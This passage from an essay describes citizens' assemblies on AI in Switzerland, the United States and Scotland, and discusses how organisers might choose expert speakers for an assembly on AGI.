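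A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a freer agenda. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. The volunteers made up only about one in forty of the people invited and were more educated than the other respondents, although the lottery corrected much of the education gap.

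The 40 citizens met over two weekends in November 2025. They heard presentations from a professor at the centre that organised the event, two members of parliament and a speaker from the organisation CH++. They could question the speakers, but the programme had no debate between experts with opposing views on AGI. They then chose five issues themselves and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. On average, they too said they saw AI more favourably at the end.

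In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but none of its proposals concerned whether anyone should build AGI. The members may have thought that a Swiss assembly could do little about it, or the speakers may have steered them towards more immediate problems.

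American assemblies have also dealt with present uses of AI. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* describes an assembly that Baobao Zhang helped to organise, in which 40 randomly selected residents met online over eight days to discuss systems such as face recognition and health software. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, presents the assembly as an alternative to powerful individuals making decisions behind closed doors. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers another event, held in October 2025, on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers. In Scotland, a report from the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* project recommends an assembly that has not yet taken place.

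The closest thing to a public discussion of AGI itself is the Harvard event with Nate Soares, but the audience had chosen to come and heard from only one invited expert. Kestin and Soares found that people became more worried and more confident in their estimates of the risk, including some whose estimates hadn't changed. Meta's participants came to view AI more favourably, while Soares's audience became more fearful of it. The two groups discussed very different subjects, but the contrast suggests that whoever picks the topic and the speakers may influence the result.

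Choosing speakers would be especially hard for an assembly on AGI, because inviting one expert from each extreme would leave out the many researchers in between. Organisers could instead choose some of the experts by lottery, as they do the citizens, from a long list of AI researchers, and reserve a few places for people who work on the most advanced systems. Most of the experts would then probably be unsure about AGI, and the citizens could ask them why.
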